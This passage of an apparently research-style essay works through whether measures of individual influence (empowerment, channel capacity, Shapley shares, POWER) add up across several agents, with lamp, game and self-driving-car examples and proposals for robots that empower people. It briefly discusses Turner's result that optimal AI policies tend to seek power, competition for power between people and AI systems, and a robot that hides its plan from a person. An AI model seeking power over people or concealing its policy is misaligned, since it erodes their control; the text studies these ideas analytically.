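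Searches with other numbers of actions and outcomes found no exception, and Capdepuy conjectured in the thesis that doubling is the limit for channels of the size in the main search. It isn't the limit for all channels. *On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (Seshadri, Leditzky and colleagues, 2022) constructs a channel from a guessing game. Ann and Ben each choose a number from 1 to m and guess the other's number. A screen shows the two numbers if both guesses are right and a random pair otherwise. If Ann and Ben coordinate, they always guess right and can send 2 log₂ m bits, which is 19.9 bits when m is 1,000.

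If Ann and Ben choose independently, they can guess right often only by using very few numbers. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that total capacity falls to zero as m grows. That is too low, because if Ben always makes the same choice and the same guess, Ann can decide whether the screen shows one particular pair or a random one, which lets her send about 1 bit by herself. But total capacity stays below 2 bits however large m is, so the ratio of joint to total capacity has no upper limit.

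When people choose independently, the right ceiling for checking the sum of their individual figures is total capacity, which is harder to compute than joint capacity. Seshadri and colleagues explain that requiring independence makes the maximisation nonconvex, so a search can get stuck at a local maximum, and that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Joint capacity is easy to compute with a standard algorithm, but the guessing game shows that this ceiling can be far too high.

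Coordination can also add more information to the outcome than the coordinated switches share. With the shaded bulbs, switches that match two-thirds of the time share 0.082 bits, and this raises the information the outcome carries by 0.085 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the shared information, and they suggest that this information may somehow count twice.

If the switches match with probability s, and each is up half the time, the outcome carries H(s) + s bits and the switches share 1 − H(s) bits. The entropy curve is almost flat near s = ½, so raising s slightly barely lowers H(s), while the s term grows by the full increase. At s = 0.51, the switches share 0.0003 bits and the outcome carries 0.0097 bits more than at s = ½, over thirty times as much. Noorzad, Effros and Langberg (2016), in *The Unbounded Benefit of Encoder Cooperation for the k-user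 MAC*, study a helper who hears from all the transmitters and sends each of them a few bits. They prove that, for a class of channels that includes this one, the gain per bit of help grows without limit as the amount of help shrinks to zero.

Coordination doesn't let Ann and Ben convey more information through their own choices, however. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that if both follow a common signal C, the most information their actions can add to what the signal already contains, I(A,B;R|C), is the total capacity. With the lamp that responds only when the switches agree, Ann and Ben can reach 1 bit by both copying the same coin flip, but the lamp then shows only how the coin landed, not anything they chose.

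### A floor and a ceiling for the sum

Fix one mixture of actions for Ann and one for Ben, and let them choose independently. The chain rule of information theory lets an onlooker count what the outcome reveals about one person first and then about the other:

I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R|A)

The last term isn't Ben's individual figure, because it assumes that the onlooker already knows what Ann did. To compare it with I(B;R), apply the chain rule in both orders to what Ann's action and the outcome together reveal about Ben's action:

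I(B;A,R) = I(A;B) + I(B;R|A) = I(B;R) + I(A;B|R)

Since Ann and Ben choose independently, I(A;B) is zero, which leaves

I(B;R|A) = I(B;R) + I(A;B|R)

Mutual information is never negative, so I(B;R|A) is at least as large as I(B;R). The same holds with Ann and Ben swapped. Putting these results into the first equation gives

I(A;R) + I(B;R) ≤ I(A,B;R) ≤ I(A;R|B) + I(B;R|A)

The left sum adds each person's figure, computed with the other's action as unseen noise. The middle value is the information the outcome gives about both people's actions together. The right sum adds each person's figure, computed as if the other's action had been seen. The gap on both sides is I(A;B|R), so the middle value is always exactly halfway between the two sums. Capdepuy's thesis calls this gap synergy. It is what someone who has seen the outcome would learn about Ben's action from being told Ann's.

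The table applies this to several examples, including the hall where Ann picks one of three doors and Ben bars one. Everybody chooses each of their actions equally often.

| | Sum with others unseen (bits) | Everyone together (bits) | Sum with others seen (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-switch lamp | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two bulbs behind one shade | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Hall with three doors | 1.45 | 1.97 | 2.50 |
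| Separate lamps | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two-switch lamp shows only whether the switches match, so Ann and Ben have 0 bits each if neither sees the other's switch, although together they determine the outcome completely. If each sees the other's switch, each has 1 bit, but adding them counts the same bit twice. In the hall, Ann has 1.06 bits and Ben 0.39 if neither sees the other's choice. Ben's figure is above zero because the outcome reveals something about his choice. For example, if Ann reaches the second room, he can't have barred the second door.

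The left-hand inequality can fail if people's actions are not independent. Suppose Ann and Ben have separate lamps but set their switches by the same coin flip. The lamps reveal 1 bit about Ann's switch and 1 bit about Ben's, but only 1 bit about the two together, because the same flip determines both switches.

The same argument works for more people, applied at each step as the onlooker learns about them one at a time. If ten people each have a switch to a lamp that is on when an odd number of switches are up, and each sets their switch by tossing a coin, the three quantities are 0, 1 and 10 bits.

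### When people collide and their bits still add

The individual figures add up exactly when synergy is zero. Capdepuy and colleagues test a case where this isn't obvious, with two agents moving simultaneously on a line of tiles. Neither agent moves if one heads for a tile the other is not leaving, or if they are on neighbouring tiles and head towards each other. If both head for the same empty tile, one of them gets it at random. The outcome is the positions of both agents after one step.

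| Starting position | Total / joint capacity, left or right only (bits) | Total / joint capacity, with staying put allowed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Touching | 2 / 2 | 2.5 / 2.58 |
| One empty tile between them | 2 / 2 | 2.92 / 3 |
| Two empty tiles between them | 2 / 2 | 3.17 / 3.17 |

If the agents can only go left or right, each has 1 bit and the sum of 2 bits is exact, even when they touch and can block each other. All four pairs of moves lead to different positions, so the result always shows what each agent tried to do. This changes if they can also stay put, because a blocked agent ends up in the same place as one that never moved. When they start out touching, four of the nine pairs of moves leave both where they were. That leaves six different outcomes, which gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

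Capdepuy and colleagues sort channels by the effect of coordination. They call separate lamps non-interfering. The two-switch lamp is weakly interfering, because what Ann can send depends on what Ben sends but coordination doesn't raise the lamp's capacity. The shaded bulbs and the touching agents that can stay put are strongly interfering, because coordination raises their capacity.

These classes don't determine whether individual figures add. The two-switch lamp gains nothing from coordination, but its figures add up to 0 or 2 bits instead of 1. Figures can add exactly for the touching agents, even though they do gain from coordination. These agents reach their total capacity of 2.5 bits when each moves away from the other half the time and otherwise stays or pushes with equal probability. Each agent then has 1.25 bits, whether or not the onlooker has seen the other's move. Seeing that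 move makes no difference because, if both end up where they started, each must have stayed or pushed, and learning which of these one agent did reveals nothing about the other.

### One profile for everybody

The left-hand inequality holds only at a common profile, where Ann's figure and Ben's are calculated with the same policy for Ben. When it holds, someone who has only individual figures can add them to get a lower bound on what people can do together.

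The usual figures for the two-switch lamp don't meet this condition. Ann has 1 bit if she varies her switch while Ben is idle, and Ben has 1 bit if he varies his while Ann is idle. Neither can be idle and vary a switch at the same time, so no profile gives both figures at once. The overcount grows with the number of people. With a ten-switch lamp, ten people have 1 bit each. Cohen's ten prisoners with their single key also have 1 bit each, although the room's eleven possible outcomes can carry at most 3.46 bits.

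Without a common profile, the sum can also be too low. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a switch, and a lamp lights only when both switches are up. If each person's figure assumes that the other's switch is down, both figures are 0 bits. Yet Ann and Ben can together send 1 bit if she keeps her switch up and he varies his. Because the sum can be too high or too low, no standard correction could turn a sum of figures that assume other people are idle into a total.

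Empowerment makes the condition harder to meet because it is a maximum. Ann's figure uses whichever mixture of her actions is most informative given Ben's policy, and under a common profile, Ben's figure must be computed with Ann using that same mixture. Everyone's mixture therefore has to be the most informative one given everyone else's. Shah and colleagues compute this kind of equilibrium for their pendulums and flocks. With the two-switch lamp, at least one of Ann and Ben has 0 bits at any such equilibrium, so the sum never exceeds the 1 bit that the lamp can carry.

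Shah and colleagues report the average empowerment of a flock of 125 agents. Because of the common profile, 125 times that average is at most the information that the whole flock could send at once in their model. Each agent senses only its own heading, which can lower its measured empowerment but not raise it.

An equilibrium between people who pursue other goals doesn't meet the condition. If Ann and Ben both want the light on, one equilibrium has her switch up and his down. Each has 1 bit of empowerment against the other's policy, because the calculation for each person replaces their own equilibrium policy with a coin toss. The sum is again 2 bits.

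An analyst can avoid this by measuring the information in what people actually do at the equilibrium. That information is zero for both, since neither switch ever moves. Rommeswinkel's measure of freedom works this way, so the sum of people's freedom in bits can't exceed the information they jointly convey, provided they choose their strategies independently.

### Adding up guarantees

The sum of people's worst-case figures never exceeds what they can do together, even though these figures also come from separate calculations that each assume a different set of opponents. This is because each person's guarantee holds whatever the others do, including when everyone uses their guarantees at the same time.

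The proof is short if people choose definite actions. Suppose each person i can guarantee any one of k_i non-overlapping sets of outcomes by taking a suitable action; that is, person i is alpha-effective for each set.

1. Let everybody pick one of their sets and take the action that guarantees it.
2. The outcome has to lie in all the picked sets at once, so each combination of picks leads to at least one outcome.
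3. Two different combinations can't lead to the same outcome. At least one person picked a different set, and that person's sets don't overlap.
4. There must therefore be at least k₁ × k₂ × … × k_N outcomes.

Taking logarithms gives

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ k_N ≤ log₂ (number of outcomes)

The sum can't exceed total capacity either. If each person independently picks one of the sets of outcomes they can guarantee, with equal chances, the outcome reveals every pick and so carries the whole sum. With separate lamps, Ann and Ben can each guarantee either of two sets, so the sum is 2 bits, which equals the total capacity with four outcomes. With the two-switch lamp, neither can guarantee anything, so the sum is 0 bits.

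The proof fails for beta-effectiveness, where a person may choose an action after learning what the others do. Ann and Ben are each beta-effective for both light and dark, so if the proof held, the lamp would need four outcomes, but it has only two. Step 1 fails because Ann's action depends on Ben's and his depends on hers. If she picks light and he picks dark, no pair of actions gives them both what they picked. Peleg's example of two people choosing shirts has the same problem, since they can't both dress second.

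A similar argument covers guarantees that rely on chance. Write W_A and W_B for Ann's and Ben's minimax capacities. Each of them has a saddle-point mixture that conveys at least that much whatever the other does. If both use these mixtures, independently, they are at a common profile, and

W_A + W_B ≤ I(A;R) + I(B;R) ≤ I(A,B;R)

In the hall with three doors, both people should choose evenly. Their worst-case figures are then the 1.06 and 0.39 bits found above, which add up to 1.45, less than the 1.97 bits they convey together. If each could see the other's choice before trying to frustrate it, the worst-case figures would be even lower, so their sum would still be below 1.97.

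Safe sums can be very low, though. In the game with a kingmaker and two candidates, the sum is 0 bits. It leaves out all 1.585 bits of power over which option is chosen, because nobody can exercise any of that power without someone else's help.

### Crediting people in sequence

If individual figures undercount or overcount the total, an analyst can divide up the total instead. The chain rule does this for people taken in a given order. With the two-switch lamp and both switches random, an onlooker who considers Ann first gives her 0 bits, because the lamp alone reveals nothing about her switch, and gives Ben the whole bit. In the other order, Ann gets the whole bit. Averaging over the two orders gives each of them ½ bit.

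This average is a Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed dividing the worth of a group by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. For two people who act independently, Ann's share is

½ I(A;R) + ½ I(A;R|B) = I(A;R) + ½ I(A;B|R)

Each person gets their own figure plus half of the synergy. With the shaded bulbs, Ann and Ben get ¾ bit each. In the hall, Ann gets 1.32 bits and Ben gets 0.65.

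The shares are never negative, and they add up exactly to the information the outcome gives about everyone's actions. They also correspond to rates at which people can send messages. At one corner of the lamp's capacity region, Ben sends the whole bit and Ann sends nothing, and at the other corner their roles are swapped. Ann and Ben can reach the midpoint, where each sends half a bit per round, by taking turns.

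But Ann's ½ bit no longer measures what she could do in any particular situation. It is the average of her 0 bits when she can't see how Ben's coin landed and her 1 bit when she can. It would fall to ⅓ bit if Carol also got a switch to the same lamp and tossed a coin.

A person's share also grows as their behaviour becomes less predictable. Suppose Ann still tosses a coin but Ben raises his switch on only one evening in ten, at random. The lamp still carries 1 bit, of which Ann's share is 0.77 and Ben's is 0.23. If he stopped touching his switch, his share would fall to zero and hers would rise to 1 bit. Ben's share is half the entropy of his own behaviour. He may flick the switch for no purpose, and doing so makes Ann less able to control the lamp, yet he still receives part of the bit.

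Giving every order the same weight is a choice too. Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022), in *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, study alternatives that include random-order values, which can give some orders more weight than others. If Ann comes last with probability w, she gets w bits of the lamp and Ben gets the rest, so the weights can be chosen to produce any division. Equal weights treat Ann and Ben alike, which seems fair when nothing distinguishes them, but the lamp's wiring doesn't require equal weights.

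*Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) uses a related average but gives shares to groups as well as to individuals. A group gets credit only for information that its smaller subgroups don't already provide. For the lamp with both switches random, this gives 0 bits to Ann, 0 to Ben and 1 to the pair. That describes the lamp better than half a bit each, since an onlooker learns nothing about the lamp from either switch alone, but it doesn't divide the total into individual figures.

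Dividing up capacity, instead of the information in a given pattern of behaviour, requires a figure for Ann's capacity alone, which again depends on what Ben does. In the hall, Ann and Ben have a joint capacity of 2 bits, because by coordinating they can choose any of the four outcomes. If each person's capacity alone is their worst-case figure, Ann's share of the 2 bits is 1.33. If it is their capacity while the other sticks to one known door, her share is 1.29. Averaging over orders makes the shares add up, but they still depend on an assumption about other people.

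### People who do not interact

Plain addition is exact, whatever anyone assumes, if Ann's actions affect one part of the outcome, Ben's affect another, and neither has any influence on the other's part. Write R_A and R_B for the two parts. The table of probabilities then splits into two:

p(r_A, r_B | a, b) = p(r_A | a) × p(r_B | b)

Given both actions, the uncertainty about the outcome is the sum of the uncertainties about its parts. Before anyone knows the actions, the uncertainty about the whole outcome is at most the sum for the two parts. Subtracting one from the other gives

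I(A,B;R) ≤ I(A;R_A) + I(B;R_B)

This holds even if Ann and Ben coordinate. The right-hand side is largest when each uses their own most informative mixture, and if they do so independently, the two sides are equal. Total capacity, joint capacity and the sum of the individual figures are therefore equal. Ben's policy doesn't appear in Ann's channel, p(r_A | a), so her empowerment is the same whether he is idle, hostile or looking after himself.

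How closely people meet this condition depends on how many steps the calculation covers. The agents on the line have three moves each when they can stay put, and with two empty tiles between them they can't collide in one step, so their total is exactly twice log₂ 3, or 3.17 bits. But one step towards each other would put them on adjacent tiles, so a calculation over two steps would have to allow for collisions.

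Distance matters similarly in the flock that Shah and colleagues simulate. They measured how strongly one agent's actions affect another's later state, and the average effect was nearly eight trillion times weaker between the most distant pairs than between the closest. Over the period they consider, adding the bits of two agents on opposite sides of the flock therefore gives almost exactly the right total. Neighbours can affect each other's headings, so adding their bits may give the wrong total.

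## Can power over goals be added when people's goals conflict?

If Ann wants the lamp on and Ben wants it off, exactly one of them succeeds on any evening. A total of their power ought to reflect this, but a total in bits can't, because capacity doesn't depend on what anyone wants. In 2021 Jacob Stavrianos proved a theorem about totals of POWER, the goal-based measure that Harris and simonsdsuo later adapted to a human and an AI.

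### POWER for one agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define POWER as the best result an agent could achieve, averaged over many possible goals. In state s the agent has

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total discounted reward under the best policy for a goal. The rest of the formula matches Harris and simonsdsuo's version.

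Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of ½. An agent that can pick either of two states and stay there has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, keeping options open is best for most goals and usually increases POWER. They add that nobody had yet formally understood whether agents that seek POWER tend to take it from others.

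For a one-off choice the definition shrinks to

POWER = E over goals r of max over actions a of r(a)

If Ann scores 1 when the lamp is as she wants it and 0 otherwise, her POWER is her average chance of success when she does her best. POWER involves no logarithm, unlike goal-based power in bits.

### Several agents and one profile

midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the measure to people who act on the same world. These are the screen names of Stavrianos and Alex Turner, the lead author of the earlier paper. In their setting each player i first learns their own type, t_i, which determines their goal. Everyone then acts at once, and player i receives a reward r_i(t_i, a) that depends on the whole list of actions, a.

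Now fix a profile σ, and write σ₋ᵢ for everyone's policies except player i's. If player i has type t_i and takes action a_i, the expected reward is

f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) = E[r_i(t_i, a)]

The average covers everything player i doesn't know, namely the other players' types and the actions that their policies then produce. Player i's POWER is the best of these expected rewards, averaged over types:

POWER(i, σ) = E over t_i of max over a_i of f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ)

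This fixed-policy figure for Ann's POWER depends on what Ben does but not on what Ann does, because taking the maximum replaces her actual policy with her best one.

### The constant-sum theorem

Suppose the players' rewards always add up to the same constant c. Stavrianos's theorem is that their POWERs then add up to at least c, and to exactly c only when σ is an equilibrium. The proof takes four steps:

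1. Whatever player i's type, the best action earns at least as much as the policy the player actually follows.
2. Averaging over types, POWER(i, σ) is at least U_i(σ), the reward player i can expect when everyone follows σ.
3. Adding up over players, the sum of the POWERs is at least the sum of the U_i(σ). That sum is c, because the rewards add up to c whatever happens.
4. The two sums are equal only if every player's policy is already a best response for every type that can occur, and such a profile is an equilibrium.

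In the lamp example, let Ann want light and Ben want dark, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The constant is 1.

| What they do | Ann's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum | What Ann and Ben actually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leave their switches down | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Ann leaves hers down, Ben raises his one time in ten | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Both toss coins | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ |

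In general, if Ann raises her switch with probability p and Ben raises his with probability q, the sum is

1 + |p − ½| + |q − ½|

The excess over the constant is the total that the players lose by not playing their best responses. In the first row Ann gets 0 and could get 1, while Ben can't do any better, so the excess is 1. Ben's figure includes what he gains because Ann leaves her switch down, but Ann's figure is calculated as if she raises it, so adding the two counts her mistake twice.

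With more players, the same opportunity can be counted more times. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol each show heads or tails, and whoever differs from the other two wins a pound. If all three match, they split it. When everyone shows heads, any of them could win the whole pound by switching to tails, so their POWERs add up to £3 although there is only £1 to win. If all three choose by tossing a coin, they are at an equilibrium and each has a POWER of a third of a pound.

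Stavrianos gives the example of a chess game between two beginners. Each plays badly enough that the other could win with the best strategy. Both therefore have the power to win, but they can't both win.

Adding people's empowerment in bits can overcount even at an equilibrium, because each figure is a maximum calculated by replacing people's actual policies. POWER is also a maximum, but at an equilibrium each person's actual policy already achieves it, so everyone can expect the reward given by their own figure at the same time.

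### Goals that vary, and the units of reward

POWER averages over many goals, but the theorem severely restricts how those goals can vary. If Ann and Ben's goals are independent, they want the same thing on half of all evenings, and their rewards then add up to 2 or 0 instead of 1. More generally, if rewards had to add up to c for every combination of goals, Ann's reward could not depend on her goal, because changing her goal alone would not change anyone else's reward to make up for a change in hers.

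The theorem can still cover varying goals if they vary together. For example, a coin flip could determine each evening which of the two people wants light, while the other wants dark. This works because the proof requires the rewards to add up to c only for combinations of goals that occur.

How the analyst scales the rewards also matters. If light is worth 2 to Ann and dark is worth 1 to Ben, their rewards no longer have a constant sum, although their wishes are as opposed as before. Halving Ann's rewards makes the theorem apply again, but her success then counts for no more than his in the total.

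### Why Turner gave up the worst case

In the discussion under Stavrianos's post, Turner recounts first defining power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, whatever one's goal, which is a worst-case measure. Turner came to think that this "wasn't quite right" but made little progress until working with Stavrianos. An analogy with the single-agent case then replaced it. A single agent's POWER describes what it can do in its current situation, which is the state of the world. Turner reasoned that in a one-off game, a player's situation is what the other players are doing.

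Turner doesn't give a case in which the minimum fails. In the lamp example, the minimum is ½ for both Ann and Ben however they behave, so it would leave out the opportunity Ann has when Ben's habits are predictable. The two definitions agree at any equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game, because each player gets exactly what they could guarantee. With three players, the definitions can differ. In the game with the pound, any two players can keep the third from winning anything by showing one head and one tail. Everyone's minimum is therefore 0, although somebody always gets the money.

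Adam Shimi, another researcher, was at first unimpressed by the theorem because it seemed obvious that when one side plays a constant-sum game better, the others are less able to get what they want. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious beforehand. Turner had expected the POWERs to add up to the constant at every profile, and at first didn't believe Stavrianos's claim. On rereading, Shimi traced the misunderstanding to treating POWER as a player's prospects of winning, when it measures how well the player could do if nobody else changed anything, and became somewhat more enthusiastic.

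Shimi's other criticism is harder to answer. An analyst can compute a worst-case figure without knowing what other people will do, whereas the new definition creates "a whole new complex problem of inferring strategies". Shimi acknowledged that Stavrianos partly avoids this by considering equilibria, which an analyst can compute without watching anyone play. In a two-player constant-sum game, all equilibria give the same rewards, so it doesn't matter which one the analyst finds. It does matter in the example with the pound. One equilibrium is for Ann and Ben to show heads and Carol to show tails, since nobody can gain by switching, and the POWERs are then 0, 0 and £1 instead of a third of a pound each.

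A third commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, disliked the idea that people have more total power when they all play worse. He suggested measuring "useful power", meaning each player's share of the total. Turner thought it misleading to treat the total as constant when it varies. The lamp example gives another reason to avoid shares. In the second row of the table, Ann's share would be 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, which matches neither the 0.9 she could get nor the 0.1 she does get.

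### Does better play lower the sum?

Stavrianos writes that players' collective POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve, because others lose the chance to exploit their mistakes. This is true in the lamp example if improving means moving towards the equilibrium, but it can be false if improving means doing better against their actual opponent.

Suppose Ben raises his switch one time in ten and Ann tosses a coin. She has a POWER of 0.9 and he has 0.5, for a sum of 1.4. Ann then notices Ben's habit and always puts her switch up. Her chance of light rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but she has also become predictable, so Ben could now get dark every time by raising his switch. His POWER rises to 1 and the sum to 1.9.

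Repeated improvement needn't lower the sum either. Suppose both switches start down and Ann and Ben take turns adjusting their own. Ann raises hers to get light, Ben raises his to get dark, Ann lowers hers to get light, and Ben lowers his to get dark, so both switches are down again. Each change is the best available to the person who makes it, but the sum stays at 2 throughout.

In Turner's version of the argument, better play makes people less exploitable, which lowers total POWER. The second step holds in the lamp example, since Ben's POWER is exactly what he could gain by exploiting Ann's policy. The first step fails because a player who exploits someone else often becomes exploitable too.

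### Is one person's gain another's loss?

Stavrianos also proposes a separate principle of "power-scarcity", that players tend to gain POWER at one another's expense. The theorem supports this only when we compare equilibria with the same constant. Suppose Ann and Ben both toss coins, and then a mirror is added that lets Ann see Ben's switch before she sets hers. She gets light every time, so her POWER rises from ½ to 1 and his falls from ½ to 0.

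Away from equilibrium, both people can gain POWER. If Ann and Ben stop tossing coins and leave their switches down, each one's POWER rises from ½ to 1. If only Ben stops tossing his coin, he becomes easier to beat and Ann's POWER rises to 1, but his remains ½ because she is still unpredictable.

The theorem rules out everyone having little POWER at once at every profile. If Ben's behaviour leaves Ann with only 0.6, Ben must have at least 0.4. The theorem sets no upper limit on their combined POWER, so Turner says only that when goals conflict, one person's gain has to be another's loss "after 'some point'".

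### Goals that partly agree

Step 2 of the proof doesn't need a constant sum. In any game, the POWERs add up to at least the total reward that people actually expect, and the two are equal at an equilibrium. But without a constant sum, that total can vary. When Ann and Ben's goals are independent and private, the equilibria described earlier give sums anywhere from 1 to 1.5.

When everyone has the same rewards, the opposite extreme from a constant-sum game, the sum of POWERs isn't always as high as it could be. In the lamp example, at the equilibrium where Ann and Ben both want light but toss coins, each has a POWER of ½, although each would have 1 if the other cooperated. Stavrianos had suspected that the sum would be at its maximum, because each player would have the POWER they'd have if the others did exactly what that player wanted.

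The sum can also reach its maximum when nobody succeeds. If both people want light and leave their switches down, each could turn the lamp on alone, so each has a POWER of 1. But if both flip their switches up, the lamp stays off.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study AI agents that act for different people, and one of their examples has interests that conflict only in part. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car scores 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road, but loses 3 or 2 respectively if the other car takes the same route. We can compute the POWERs from these scores:

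| Routes | Total score | First car's POWER | Second car's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the beach road | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First on the motorway, second on the beach road | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Both on the motorway | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does. The sum of POWERs falls from 12 to 9 when one car switches to the motorway, and to 6 when the other does too. Both of Stavrianos's claims seem to hold, since better play lowers the sum and each car's switch reduces the other's POWER. Yet the total score rises from 0 to 8 and then falls to 6, so we can infer little from the fall in POWER about whether the cars are doing well.

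Stavrianos hoped that some measure of how similar people's rewards are would predict the sum of POWERs between the two extremes. Sourbut and colleagues, who don't use POWER, relate similarity to the gap between the best average score that the players could reach together, which is 4 for the cars, and the average if each could somehow have its own favourite outcome, which is 6. They prove an upper limit on this gap that shrinks to zero as the players' preferences become identical. Similarity alone can't determine the sum of POWERs, because when Ann and Ben both want light, their preferences are identical but the sum is 1 at one equilibrium and 2 at another.

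In a constant-sum game, whatever one player loses by a mistake goes to somebody else. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games that aren't constant-sum, tiny departures from best responses can take everyone from their ideal outcome to nearly their worst.

In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, Stavrianos (2021) found a limit that applies whether or not people's goals conflict. The IMPACT of an action is how much it shifts the expected value of some outcome, given what influenced the action. The variances of everyone's IMPACT can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome. In the lamp example, if light counts as 1 and dark as 0, and Ann tosses a coin while Ben raises his switch one time in ten, the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Ann's IMPACT accounts for 0.16 of this and Ben's for none, because the lamp is on half the time whatever he does. The limit resembles the lower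 bound on joint information in bits, which also doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Stavrianos conjectured a link between IMPACT and POWER but didn't prove one.

### Gaining power over time

Turner and Stavrianos wanted to understand competition for resources, including between people and AI systems. In a one-off game, however, a player's POWER depends only on what the others do, so nobody can gain it by their own choice. Ann can gain POWER for this evening only by acting beforehand, for example by fitting the mirror herself.

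Stavrianos planned to extend the theorem to games with many steps, but no such extension seems to have followed. Harris and simonsdsuo's version of POWER covers many steps, but the human in it learns alone, and it has no theorem about sums. Li and Dennis measure power as the harm that a teammate could do. They point out that when agents care about power itself, the usual guarantee that an equilibrium exists no longer applies, because what an agent gains then depends directly on people's policies as well as on their actions.

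For players with fixed, known goals, the proof itself carries over to many steps. Suppose their rewards add up to c in every state, and their policies are best responses from every state onwards. Using the formula for POWER with discounting, the sum is

((1 − γ)/γ) × (c/(1 − γ) − c) = c

in every state. Any move that takes one player to a state where they have more POWER must therefore reduce the others' by the same total amount.

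Stavrianos's post treats rewards as goals. Turner, who has since attached a warning to a copy of the post, now considers this a misconception about how AI systems learn, because rewards in training shape a system's behaviour and needn't become its goals. The algebra still holds, but anyone who applies it to an AI system has to find out what goals the system pursues.

The multi-step result also depends on the constant sum. For example, if Ann and Ben both want light but are stuck tossing coins, the mirror raises both their POWERs from ½ to 1.

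## What do proposals for AI that empowers people assume about everyone else?

A robot that tries to increase people's power has to predict what those people will do. Heitzig and Potham have designed two such robots. Both start from a list of goals that each person might have and steer towards states in which people could reach many of them, without trying to find out what anyone actually wants. The designs differ in what they assume people expect of one another and of the robot.

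### What people expect and what happens

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, separate the chance of success that a person believes they have from the chance they really have. Write s for the state of the world, g for a goal, a for the person's own action, b for other people's actions and c for the robot's. U(s′, g) is 1 if the next state s′ fulfils the goal and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount for delay. The calculation has five steps:

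1. The person judges each action by its believed value: Q_m(s, g, a) = E_{b∼μ} min_c E[U(s′, g) + γ V_m(s′, g)]. Here μ stands for the person's fixed beliefs about other people, and c ranges over the actions that the robot has not ruled out.
2. The robot predicts the person's policy. With probability ν the person acts from habit, which includes social norms. Otherwise the person picks an action with probability proportional to e^(βQ_m), which means at random if β is 0 and almost always the best-looking action if β is large.
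3. Averaging Q_m over this policy gives V_m(s, g), the believed chance of success.
4. The effective chance is V_e(s, g) = E[U(s′, g) + γ V_e(s′, g)]. This average uses the policies that the robot predicts for everybody, including its own, and runs over all the goals that the other people might have.
5. The person's power is W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V_e(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that one certain success counts for more than two 50% chances of success. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2.

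These steps don't require the beliefs in μ to be correct, so the robot can work out each person's policy separately and then choose its own, without finding an equilibrium among the people. This avoids most of the problems with multiple equilibria. But if the same state can recur, the first three steps can have several solutions even for one person, because someone who expects to blunder later has less reason to be careful now.

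The two-switch lamp shows how much the two chances can differ. Suppose the robot doesn't interfere, Ann and Ben always take the action that looks best, and each expects the other's switch to stay down. Ann raises her switch when she wants light and leaves it down when she wants dark. She is certain this will work, and Ben reasons the same way.

| Ann wants | Ben wants | Switches | Lamp | Who succeeds |
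|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | light | both up | off | nobody |
| light | dark | only Ann's up | on | Ann |
| dark | light | only Ben's up | on | Ben |
| dark | dark | both down | off | both |

Each believes that success is certain but succeeds only half the time. When both want light, they both raise their switches, which leaves the lamp off. Ann and Ben each have a power of log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit, counting only how the evening ends, with no discount for delay. With separate lamps, where each person's possible goals are to have their own lamp on or off, both always succeed and have log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit.

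Correcting their beliefs would not help, because each would then know only that the other's switch is up on half of all evenings, and could only guess.

In the 2026 version of the design, Heitzig and Potham defend ζ = 2 by comparing three situations with k possible goals. Someone who can reach any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. Someone whose world always ends up the same way has 0 bits. If each goal comes about with probability 1/k whatever the person does, the figure is negative, −log₂ k, and they read this as a powerless person facing an all-powerful "nature". Ann and Ben each take the place of nature for the other, so each one's switching lowers the other's figure without raising their own.

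### Expecting the worst of the robot

The minimum in the first step makes the person very pessimistic. It comes after the average over other people's actions, so the imagined robot picks its most harmful action after seeing what everybody does. The robot also knows the person's goal, which makes it the strongest opponent a worst-case calculation can have. Heitzig and Potham write that they include the minimum "not for realism" but to give the robot a reason to make promises.

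In their example, a robot can perform task A or task B, and a person who wants one of the two has a pair of buttons. The robot can label the buttons and bind itself to obey them. It can also perform one task straight away, or plan to react to the buttons without telling anyone which does what. If the person always takes the best-looking action, the figures are:

| What the robot does | What the person does | Chance of getting A / B when wanted | Power (bits) |
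|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the buttons and commits itself | Presses the right one | 1 / 1 | 1 |
| Performs A straight away | Nothing | 1 / 0 | 0 |
| Plans secretly to react | Guesses | ½ / ½ | −1 |

The robot would behave the same way under the secret plan as with the labelled buttons, and the only difference is what the person knows. If the model assumed that people know the robot's policy, the secret plan would also score 1 bit and the robot would gain nothing by explaining it, even though the actual person would still be guessing.

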